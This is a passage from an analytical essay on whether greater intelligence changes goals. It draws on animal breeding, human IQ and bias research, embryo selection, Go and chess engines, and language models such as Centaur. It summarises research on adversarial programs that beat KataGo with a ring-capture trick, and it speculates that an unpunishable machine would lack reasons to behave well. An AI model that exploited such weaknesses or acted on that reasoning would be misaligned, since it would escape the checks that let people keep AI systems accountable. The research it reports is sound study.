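Breeding for tameness may have let the fox cubs use an ability that other foxes also have, rather than given them a new skill, because a fox that is frightened of people won't watch their hands. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* cites a finding that fox cubs accustomed to people could follow simple pointing whether or not they came from a tame line. In its own experiments, eight-week-old wolves struggled, bit the handler and were slow to make eye contact, but those that could be tested followed a nearby pointing finger as well as dog puppies did.

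Fear doesn't explain everything, though. By four months, dogs were much better than wolves at following a brief pointing gesture from further away. *Man's Underground Best Friend* reports that domestic ferrets also show some dog-like social skills that their wild relatives lack. But animals that were never domesticated can also learn to use human signals. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* gives the examples of dolphins and seals that have worked closely with people for years.

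Later critics have questioned the fox experiment. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes descended from animals that Canadian fur farmers had been breeding since the nineteenth century, and that some of the physical changes credited to Belyaev's selection, such as spotted coats, were older than his experiment. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) denies that selection for tameness explains the physical traits domestic animals share. These objections mainly concern physical traits and do not undermine the gesture test. But the 2023 paper notes that biologists use "tameness" for less fear, less aggression, weaker reactions to stress in general and even duller senses. Any of these might have helped a cub sit still and watch a hand.

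Tryon's selection of rats for their test scores also changed their fears, and Belyaev's foxes, which he selected for calmness, scored better on tests. Both results make sense if a test measures temperament as well as ability. How much each contributes also varies with the test. *Stressfulness of the design influences consistency of cognitive measures*, a study of wild mice, found that the relation between personality and learning scores depended on how stressful the test was.

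### How far the animals changed

Some of these changes in motive were unintended. Tryon bred rats to make fewer errors, and they also became more nervous in open spaces. The engineers who gave mice better memories also made inflammation hurt them more, without intending to. But none of these animals is known to have acquired a new final goal. They still wanted food, safety and mates, though the strength of their responses to hunger, danger or pain changed.

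The gains in learning were also small and stayed within the normal range for the species. Rats bred to be "bright" made fewer wrong turns in a maze, but they lost even that advantage when the reward was escape from water. No real experiment has come close to David Brin's novels, in which people "uplift" chimpanzees and dolphins to human intelligence. If some goals appear only in minds that can reflect on their own wants, even a guppy with an unusually large brain for its species would not show them.

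## Highly intelligent people and proposals to enhance humans

Unlike Tryon's rats, people can reflect on their wants and describe them. They also differ considerably in measured intelligence. Psychologists scale IQ scores to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and about 2% of people score above 130. The human range is probably tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence, but it is wide enough to show whether more intelligent people reason differently from others and whether they want different things.

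### Biases that shrink with ability, and biases that don't

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have found that intelligent people often make fewer of the usual reasoning mistakes, particularly when they know what to guard against. In one task, people are told to assume that everything people smoke is good for the health and that people smoke cigarettes, and to judge only whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is false, but it does follow. People with higher test scores are better at accepting the premises and judging only the logic.

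The advantage can disappear when people are given no warning. Stanovich and West told one group of students in America that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. A second group read the same claim about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Psychologists call this myside bias, and students above the group's median ability showed as much of it as those below. Stanovich and West also examined 15 beliefs on which people tend to favour their own side, such as smokers' doubts about the harm of second-hand smoke. The more able half were no less biased on any of them.

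Most of these participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the whole population's, and a narrow range makes any correlation look weaker. But several of the correlations were zero. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* adds that intelligence is only weakly related to framing effects and several other classic biases when each person sees only one version of a question. However, *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) points out that, taken together, tests of rationality and tests of the ability to solve new problems do correlate positively.

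People also tend to think they are less biased than others. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) asked 653 adults in one experiment and 404 in another to rate their own biases and those of the average participant. The gap was slightly larger among people who scored higher on an ability test, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments.

The abler people showed less of three of the six biases in the second experiment, so they might have been right about themselves. But for five of the six biases, people who thought themselves unusually resistant generally weren't. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the gap comes largely from the wording of such experiments. The experimenter first tells participants that people in general have a certain bias, which gives them a reason to rate the average person high but no information about themselves.

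In 2012 the *New Yorker* ran an article called "Why smart people are stupid", which claimed that intelligence makes people more prone to bias. A forum discussion, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that the research behind it found only that cognitive ability does not reduce the bias blind spot, the tendency to overlook one's own biases.

Myside bias may persist because it involves people's goals as well as their reasoning. Someone who wants her side to be right has little reason to look for flaws in its case, and her intelligence mainly helps her defend it.

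### Patience and risk

In 2009 the economist Stephen Burks and his colleagues reported that, among 1,000 trainee truck drivers, those with better test scores were more patient about money and more willing to take calculated risks. A year later Thomas Dohmen and colleagues reported a similar pattern among German adults.

Some of the difference in patience between more and less intelligent people is probably a difference in calculation, not in how much they care about the future. Suppose someone can have £100 today or £110 in a month. Waiting earns 10% a month, which compounds to more than 200% a year. A person who doesn't see how good this return is may take the £100 even if he cares about his future as much as anyone does. These experiments can't show how much of the difference is due to calculation.

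### More cooperation without kinder motives

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students a reasoning test and split them at the median score. Then 66 high scorers and 64 low scorers played the prisoner's dilemma within their own groups, without knowing why they had been separated. In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate. They earned 48 points each if both did and 25 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 12 and the other got 50. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, and when a game ended the players got new partners.

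The two groups cooperated about equally at first. By the end, the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

A purely selfish player has good reason to cooperate in this game. It lasts four rounds on average, so one can work out how many points a player can expect from always defecting, and from cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good:

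| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 192 | 87 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 |

If *p* is the probability that the partner is the cooperative kind, cooperating earns more when

$$192p + 87(1-p) > 125p + 100(1-p), \qquad \text{so } p > \frac{13}{80} \approx 0.16$$

A selfish player should therefore cooperate if she thinks there is at least a one in six chance that her partner will too. If the chance of another round falls to 50%, she should cooperate only if she thinks the chance that her partner will is at least 38%. When Proto and colleagues ran that version with 110 other students, cooperation was low in both groups except in one session of high scorers. People who cooperated out of kindness would have had much the same reason to do so in the shorter games.

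The low scorers fell behind mostly by defecting just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but usually lost them their partner's trust. The researchers compare this to a known lapse in which people can state a rule correctly but fail to apply it. In two other games, where breaking an established agreement brought no immediate gain, the two groups kept their agreements about equally well. High scorers were also at least as quick as low scorers to punish a partner who defected. The two groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

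The researchers divided other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and concern for others. The more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference faded as everyone learned how the game worked.

In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that players cooperated less when they were shown each other's intelligence scores, because higher-scoring players put less trust in lower-scoring partners. If intelligence made people kinder, seeing the scores shouldn't matter much. In a game where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes and each preferred a different one, higher-scoring players tried to force their own choice.

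The truck drivers also played a one-round game in which one person sent money to another, who could send some back. Drivers with higher scores sent more. When replying, they returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who had not. This result is harder to explain as strategy, because returning money earns nothing when there are no further rounds. These drivers may have cared more about reciprocity, or they may have been following a habit that benefits them in ordinary life.

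### Life priorities and crime

A well-known follow-up of gifted children began in the 1970s, when researchers in America identified 13-year-olds in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 of them, by then in middle age, who had published 85 books and obtained 681 patents. Their priorities differed in ordinary ways, with the men on average putting more weight on full-time careers and high incomes, and the women on shorter hours and time for family and friends.

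The study had no comparison group of people with average scores, so it can't show whether great ability had changed anyone's values. But it does show that very able people have different priorities and disagree about work and family, much as other people do.

Crime provides better evidence of a link between intelligence and conduct. Criminologists have repeatedly found that people who score lower on intelligence tests break the law more often on average. In 1988, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested whether this was because clever offenders avoid getting caught. Among the New Zealand teenagers they studied, those who admitted to offences unknown to the police scored about as low as those the police had caught.

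This still doesn't show that intelligence gives people better ends. Children with low scores are more likely to grow up poor and do badly at school, and either might lead them into crime. People with good salaries also have more to lose by stealing, and people who plan ahead give more weight to the risk of prison, so they may obey the law out of self-interest.

### What these correlations imply for machines

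Critics of the orthogonality thesis sometimes cite these findings. They argue that if more intelligent people are more cooperative and less violent, then intelligence and goals are not independent in humans, the species we know best, and that anyone who expects machines to differ should explain why.

The correlations between intelligence and goals in people don't count against the claim that a brilliant mind *could* have terrible goals. Theodore Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, became a mathematician and killed three people with homemade bombs. The correlations are a more reasonable objection to the claim that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in the minds we actually build, though how much they support that objection depends on why they exist.

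Intelligent people may commit fewer crimes because they foresee prison, and may cooperate because they expect to meet the same partners again. A machine that nobody could punish and that no longer needed partners would have neither reason to behave well. Nearly everyone in these studies also has the same kind of brain, with the same capacity for shame and affection, and grew up among people who taught them not to hurt others. Intelligence may help people act on feelings that a machine doesn't have.

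Even with a better explanation, the correlation would be a poor guide to minds far above ours. Suppose that intelligence and kindness correlate at 0.2 and both follow the usual bell curve. Differences in intelligence then account for only 4% of the variation in kindness, and about a third of people with an IQ of 130 are less kind than the average person. Now let *x* be a person's intelligence and *y* the average kindness of people at that level, both in standard deviations from the human average. Here are two possible relations between them:

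$$y = 0.2x \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = 0.2x - 0.02x^2$$

The straight line and the curve would fit the human data almost equally well. At an IQ of 130, where *x* is 2, the line gives 0.40 and the curve gives 0.32, and researchers would need to test roughly ten thousand people to tell them apart reliably. At *x* = 20, however, the line predicts a mind four standard deviations kinder than the average person, while the curve predicts one four standard deviations less kind.

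It isn't clear what *x* = 20 would mean, because IQ scores rank people against other people, and there is no population in which to rank an IQ of 400.

In online debates about the thesis, someone compared the inference to rocketry. Large rockets tend to blow up less often than small ones, but nobody would trust an untested rocket a hundred times the size of the Saturn V. A critic replied that large rockets are safer because people spend more on testing them, while nobody tests clever brains more carefully, so the human correlation must have some other cause. That is a fair point, but it doesn't support the prediction, because we would have to know the cause to judge whether it would operate in a machine.

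### Choosing embryos

Some people hope to raise human intelligence instead of, or before, building machines that surpass it. Embryo selection is the method closest to use. A couple undergoing IVF produces several embryos, a laboratory reads the embryos' DNA, and the parents choose to implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that the best of ten embryos would have an IQ 11.5 points higher on average than one chosen at random. Choosing from a hundred embryos would raise the gain only to about 19 points.

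The figure for ten is easy to reconstruct. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Embryos from the same parents vary about half as much genetically as unrelated people do. If *h*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the laboratory can predict from genes, the expected gain is

$$1.54 \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{h^2}{2}}$$

With *h*² at 0.5, this gives Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points. With *h*² at one third, it gives about 9 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the methods of 2016 and 2017, treats that as an upper limit for ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique of the industry, uses only 0.14 in its simulation, because the gain depends on how well genes explain differences within a family. That would mean about 6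 points, even if the laboratory could measure everything the figure covers.

By 2025 parents could buy such predictions. According to a reader's comment in Aporia Magazine, the online calculator of Herasight, one of the companies selling them, shows a gain of about 7 IQ points from ten embryos. By the formula, that gain requires an *h*² of about 0.18. The company and its critics therefore disagree more about how well the predictions work among siblings than about the arithmetic, and nobody can check the predictions against the adult IQs of selected children for many years. Many couples also have far fewer than ten usable embryos. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

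Gene editing to raise intelligence is further off. The first known children from edited embryos, twins born in China in 2018, had a change intended to protect them from HIV. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so scientists would have to identify which variants cause differences in intelligence and safely change many of them.

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought it could do much more if scientists turned stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combined these to make new embryos, and selected again. According to the encyclopedia entry *iterated embryo selection*, this would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom put the upper limits of the gain at 65 IQ points after five generations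 and 130 after ten. Nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm this way.

### Whether enhanced people would keep human ends

*New Paper*, an announcement from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, described repeated selection as relevant to the strategy for making AI friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares have since suggested making some people smarter, in the hope that they could work out how to build a superintelligence safely. The proposal is attractive because such people would start with human motives. An enhanced child would develop love and guilt in the usual way, so nobody would have to specify them in a computer program.

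This is convincing for small changes. A child whose IQ is 7 points higher than a potential sibling's is still an ordinary child, and we know a great deal about people at every IQ up to about 150. We have no comparable experience with new kinds of AI.

Human motives include cruelty and the desire to dominate, and most people who have them can't do much harm because others are about as clever as they are. Someone far more able than everyone else would be free of that check. Myside bias also apparently doesn't shrink with ability, so enhanced researchers might be just as partial to their own projects as today's are, and they might build a dangerous AI sooner.

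Selection could also alter motives by accident. Rats that Tryon bred for maze scores became more fearful in open spaces, and human test scores may also depend partly on temperament. With a gain of 7 points, the effect would probably be too small to notice, but ten generations of selection could greatly change traits that nobody had thought to measure.

The practical objection to enhancing humans is the time it takes. A child conceived in 2026 won't be doing research until about 2050, which is too late if superintelligence arrives in the next decade or two.

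Repeated selection would save time, but it would lose much of the safety that makes enhancement attractive. When parents select one embryo at a time, each generation grows up, and others can see what sort of people they are before selecting again. In repeated selection, the intermediate generations exist only as cells in a laboratory, so the first person anyone could observe would be the result of all ten rounds.

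## Go and chess programs that surpassed human players

Even the most capable people are only slightly more capable than others. Go and chess programs, however, far surpass the best human players. Each program is superhuman only at its game, but experts can study its moves and compare them with their own.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's search tests the moves that its network suggests. It follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined, gets the network's estimate of the final result from there, and uses it to update the average result of every move along the line. Then it starts again. Researchers call each pass a visit. At every step, the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

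$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *n* is the number of visits to that move, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *c* sets how much the search explores.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. The move the network rates most likely has a probability of 0.6, an average result of 0.1 and 80 visits. A second move has a probability of 0.05, but an average result of 0.2 from 4 visits. The first move scores 0.17 and the second scores 0.30, so the search tries the second move next. The search can therefore end up choosing a move that the network initially rated unlikely.

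The network is strong even without the search. KataGo is a free Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's network alone plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a former world champion. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. The move looked wrong to experts, who had learned that playing so high at that stage gives the opponent too much territory along the side. Schut and colleagues write that it completely surprised the commentators and Lee. AlphaGo won the game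 and the match.

Lee later said that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were right (quoted in Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*). Griffiths would attribute moves like AlphaGo's to the lack of a subgoal that a person could identify.

The significance of move 37 is easy to overstate. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee first learned from human games, so a program trained on human play can still surprise people. The move also may not have decided the game. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to evaluate every position and found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning rose most sharply at move 50.

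### Human concepts in a program that saw no human games

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that chess players use, including passed pawns (those with no enemy pawn in their way), king safety, and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They tried to predict each concept's value in many positions, both from a simple weighted sum of the network's internal activity and directly from the board. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity, so the network must have been computing something relevant to them.

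The concepts also gained importance in an order that a chess teacher might recognise. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimates depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility mattered only later. But its play did not develop as human play has over the centuries.

When the researchers trained AlphaZero a second time, its concepts developed in a very similar way. Minsky's sparseness principle would lead us to expect this, but the two runs used the same kind of network and training method, so agreement between programs built differently would be better evidence for the principle.

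A successful prediction doesn't show that the network uses the concept, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Schut and colleagues later tested for such use with some standard chess themes by strengthening the corresponding pattern of activity inside the network. The network then solved more puzzles on those themes, so at least some of the patterns affect its moves.

McGrath's method has the same weakness as many animal experiments, because it can find only the human concepts that researchers think to look for.

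### Predicting human moves

A program can share many of our concepts and still choose different moves than we would. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that existing chess engines, including an open-source version of AlphaZero, did not predict human moves well. The researchers then adapted AlphaZero's design and trained the new program, Maia, on human games. Maia predicted people's moves much more accurately than stronger engines did, and the researchers could tune it to players of a particular level.

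*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia predicts human moves with over 50% accuracy, in a game that offers more than 30 moves per turn on average. It also found most of the human biases it examined in Maia's moves, though the bias against moving pieces backwards was no stronger in Maia than in an engine modelled on AlphaZero. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a later version that predicts human moves more accurately by accounting for both players' skill.

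Strong engines will predict some human moves badly because people make mistakes that a strong engine avoids. Part of the gap therefore comes from a difference in strength and is little evidence of a difference in style. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) also points out that Maia chooses moves without any search, so its training is not the only way it differs from the engines.

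Comparing programs with the best humans avoids some of this problem. Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of the moves professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 matched KataGo's choices. That is a lot of agreement in a game where players often have more than 200 legal moves, although some of the matching moves would have been obvious to any good player.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

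Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people might not have by looking for patterns in the network's activity that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another program and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

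These gains are less impressive when counted in puzzles, because each player had only 12 or 16 at each stage. The largest gain was five more correct answers and the smallest was one. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and some grandmasters mentioned that move in their comments but played a different one.

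In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first moved the bishop further forward, which drew a pawn into attacking it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. In another puzzle, AlphaZero's line pushed a pawn from in front of its own king, a move the grandmaster called "not natural".

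AlphaZero used ideas that chess players already knew, such as provoking pawns, sacrificing queens and gaining space, but it combined them in unusual ways and gave them different priorities. Chess teachers tell beginners to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety. Schut and colleagues suspect that such rules also narrow what experts consider. AlphaZero seemed to expose its king more readily in exchange for space and active pieces.

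The results support Minsky's view fairly well, since the grandmasters apparently could learn some concepts they had lacked. But the researchers had already discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another program. AlphaZero may have concepts that no person could learn, and this method would tend to miss them.

### Losing to a bad player

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Although the adversary loses to amateurs, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human.

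In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it. A human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search helped only a little. At ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

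People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo beats professional Go players without reliably detecting when a large group of stones is in danger. A person who could beat professionals would certainly notice this, so KataGo's skill doesn't depend on the understanding that a human of equal strength would have.

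Human experts may have similar blind spots, but nobody can freeze a grandmaster and play millions of games against him to find out. A person would also learn from the first few defeats, while KataGo's network does not change between games. That difference may explain why KataGo keeps losing, but not its original mistake, which would be surprising even in a fairly weak amateur.

### Attempts at repair

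KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after the adversary received more training, it won 47% of its games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a version of KataGo with much more of this training, then tried two repairs of their own. First, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. Second, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so perhaps it was judging the safety of a ring one part at a time.

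They then trained new adversaries against each repaired program. All three programs remained vulnerable, even at 65,536 visits per move:

| Repair | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| More training on positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The new adversaries in the table varied the old trick, using rings of other sizes or different stones inside them. A person who understands one of these positions can deal with the others just as easily. The programs learned to handle their training examples, but they did not learn the general idea that would have covered the rest.

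The repairs did make the attacks harder. Another adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They suspect that self-play causes the problem, since a program that plays only itself never has to face an opponent who plays badly in the specific way that would beat it.

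### Human players move towards the machines

Before AlphaGo, professional Go players learned by replaying top players' games and discussing them with each other. They now learn largely from AI programs, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a study of Korean players.

Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves from professional games. The quality of play had improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose substantially. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

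Some of this was copying. Gao (2022) found in *PGD*, a database of 98,043 professional games, that players chose KataGo's preferred moves much more often after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves. But Shin and colleagues showed that moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence no professional has played before. Players can't have memorised answers to all of those positions, so they probably learned something more general. "Quality" here means KataGo's evaluation, which is a reasonable measure because the program is so much stronger than people, except in positions where stones form a ring, which it can misjudge.

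Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the fates of different groups and disputed areas in Go depend on each other. Engines leave more of these conflicts unresolved than human players used to. Modern professionals have moved closer to the engines in this respect, but they have not picked up the engines' simpler habits, such as playing near the edge. The change began around 2008, when Go programs had started to improve but were still much weaker than professionals. Professionals had little apparent reason to imitate them then, so AI may not explain the whole trend.

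People and machines can therefore become more alike because people change. This also complicates the comparisons with chess players. The grandmasters had trained with engines for years before Schut and colleagues tested them, so any ideas still new to them were ones they had not picked up from those engines.

### The goal of winning

AlphaZero's designers fixed its goal, which was to win, before training began. Training could change how the network judged a position, but not how games were scored. As AlphaZero improved, it gave more weight to mobility and king safety because they helped it win.

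Someone watching Go programs might misjudge their goal. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it gave away at least three points. Programs in computer tournaments made such errors on 21% of their moves, and human professionals on 5%. This is partly because losing programs often play on in hopeless positions where a person would resign. Programs with a large lead also give up points to make their win safer, because winning by half a point is as good as winning by fifty. While either side could still win, programs made such errors on 2.1% of their moves and professionals on 4.4%.

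KataGo was still playing to win when it lost its rings of stones, but it had misjudged the position, so its defeats don't show a change of goal either.

These programs give the orthogonality thesis limited support. If the designers had rewarded losses instead of wins, the same method would presumably have produced a program that was very good at losing, and becoming more skilled would not have changed its goal to winning. But Müller and Cannon's objection was about minds that can reflect on their goals, and AlphaZero can't.

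## How language models reason compared with people

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn mostly from things people wrote, so if any machine reasons as we do, a language model should. It could give the same answers as people, make the same mistakes or take the same steps, but matching us in one of these ways doesn't guarantee matching us in the others. For example, a calculator and an accountant can get the same total by different methods.

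### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to make a model answer as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from everything that came before it. Llama's original parameters stayed fixed during training, and only a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the original number, was trained.

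They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. If *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made on trial *t*, its score over *T* trials is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t$$

Centaur scored 0.44, where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. In terms of probability, Centaur typically assigned 64% to the choice a person actually made, Llama 56% and the psychologists' models 57%. Llama therefore did about as well as the psychologists' models without any training on these experiments, though the averages don't cover exactly the same set of experiments.

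Centaur also predicted choices well when a game from its training about spaceships looking for treasure was changed to be about magic carpets. On logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had excluded from the training, the typical probability it gave to people's answers was 19%, compared with Llama's 15%. In another test, it correctly predicted 64% of people's moves but only 35% of those made by an artificial player with similar statistics, so it hadn't simply become good at predicting any sequence.

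### Predicting people and behaving like them

A model can predict someone's next choice well and still behave very differently from that person. Suppose a player makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, halfway through, when the other machine starts paying better. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but it will never switch if it plays the game by itself.

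Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a game in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping after 50 trials. People and animals change their choice within several trials of a swap. Centaur shifted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama, the model Centaur was built from, was worse at predicting human choices but behaved more like people and animals in this game. Centaur also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning.

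Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself in a game where players must decide how much to explore. It averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. But players can reach similar scores with different strategies. In this game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, and Namazova and colleagues did not find this pattern in Centaur.

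Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on what an experiment is about. They used the four tasks on which it predicted people best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the letters people had chosen, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't truly understand instructions.

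The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. The transcript shows a person who plainly isn't always choosing J, so a model meant to predict that person should ignore the instruction. The result with bare letters is stronger evidence, because people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can learn a lot from these habits without representing the task. But Centaur did best with the original text, so it must have used some of the text besides the letters.

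Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at Bristol, called Centaur "absurd". In remarks to *Science* quoted by ArnoldIT (2025), he says that it could recall up to 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in a millisecond. One would expect this sort of difference from Griffiths's argument about human limits. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *AI for Mathematics*, likewise note that computers don't share our limits on working memory and don't get tired. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even perfect predictions wouldn't explain how people think.

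*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that developed psychological theories from experiments on Centaur, a model that simulates people. It reports that such theories can also hold for real people in experiments that were not used to develop them. This supports using Centaur as a stand-in for people in some choice experiments, but it is not evidence that Centaur chooses by the same steps as people do.

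Newer general-purpose models predict people quite well without Centaur's special training. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) compared 20 models on 12 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 stood out. The general models were better than specialised ones at predicting the average person, but they underestimated how much people vary. For example, if half of a group gives away everything and the other half gives nothing, a prediction that everyone gives half is wrong for every person even though it matches the average.

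In one task, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A logical player who expects everyone else to be equally logical picks 0. But if real players average 36, the winning number is 24. A model that picks 24 has predicted the other players well, but it hasn't reasoned like the average player, who picks 36. As models improve, they could get better at predicting people while reasoning less like them.

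### Human mistakes in language models

Researchers have looked for human biases in language models because shared mistakes reveal more than shared correct answers about how the answers were reached. If two pupils make the same odd mistake in a sum, for example, one may have copied the other, or both may have learned the same faulty method.

In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that some human-like errors had appeared in OpenAI's language models and then mostly disappeared. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. As OpenAI's early models grew, they gave the tempting answer more often, but the first ChatGPT models mostly got the puzzles right. It looked as though human-like errors might be a stage that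 models pass through before they answer correctly.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven recent models for six biases, using 30 short scenarios and about 12,000 queries. Only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people. In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. For example, someone first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 km will guess a greater length than someone asked about 500 km. The effect in the models was very large, at 1.89 standard deviations.

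All seven models leaned in the opposite direction on four of the other biases. This result was reliable only for framing, because each bias was tested with just five scenarios. The models showed no availability bias, the human tendency to think something is common when examples come easily to mind.

Framing would not sway an ideal reasoner in either direction, so a reversed framing effect is still a mistake, though not the one people make. The models may be overcorrecting, although nobody has shown that this is the cause. Their training data includes much writing about framing effects, and Kraishan took the scenarios from an established benchmark that some of the models may have seen. If they are overcorrecting, they learned this mistake from people's warnings about bias rather than from people's habits.

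Kraishan also varied how much reasoning the reasoning models could write before answering, from none to 8,192 tokens. Some psychologists think many human errors come from haste. If the models' errors did too, more reasoning should remove them. Kraishan concludes that extra reasoning does not guarantee rationality, and that developers should test models for each bias separately.

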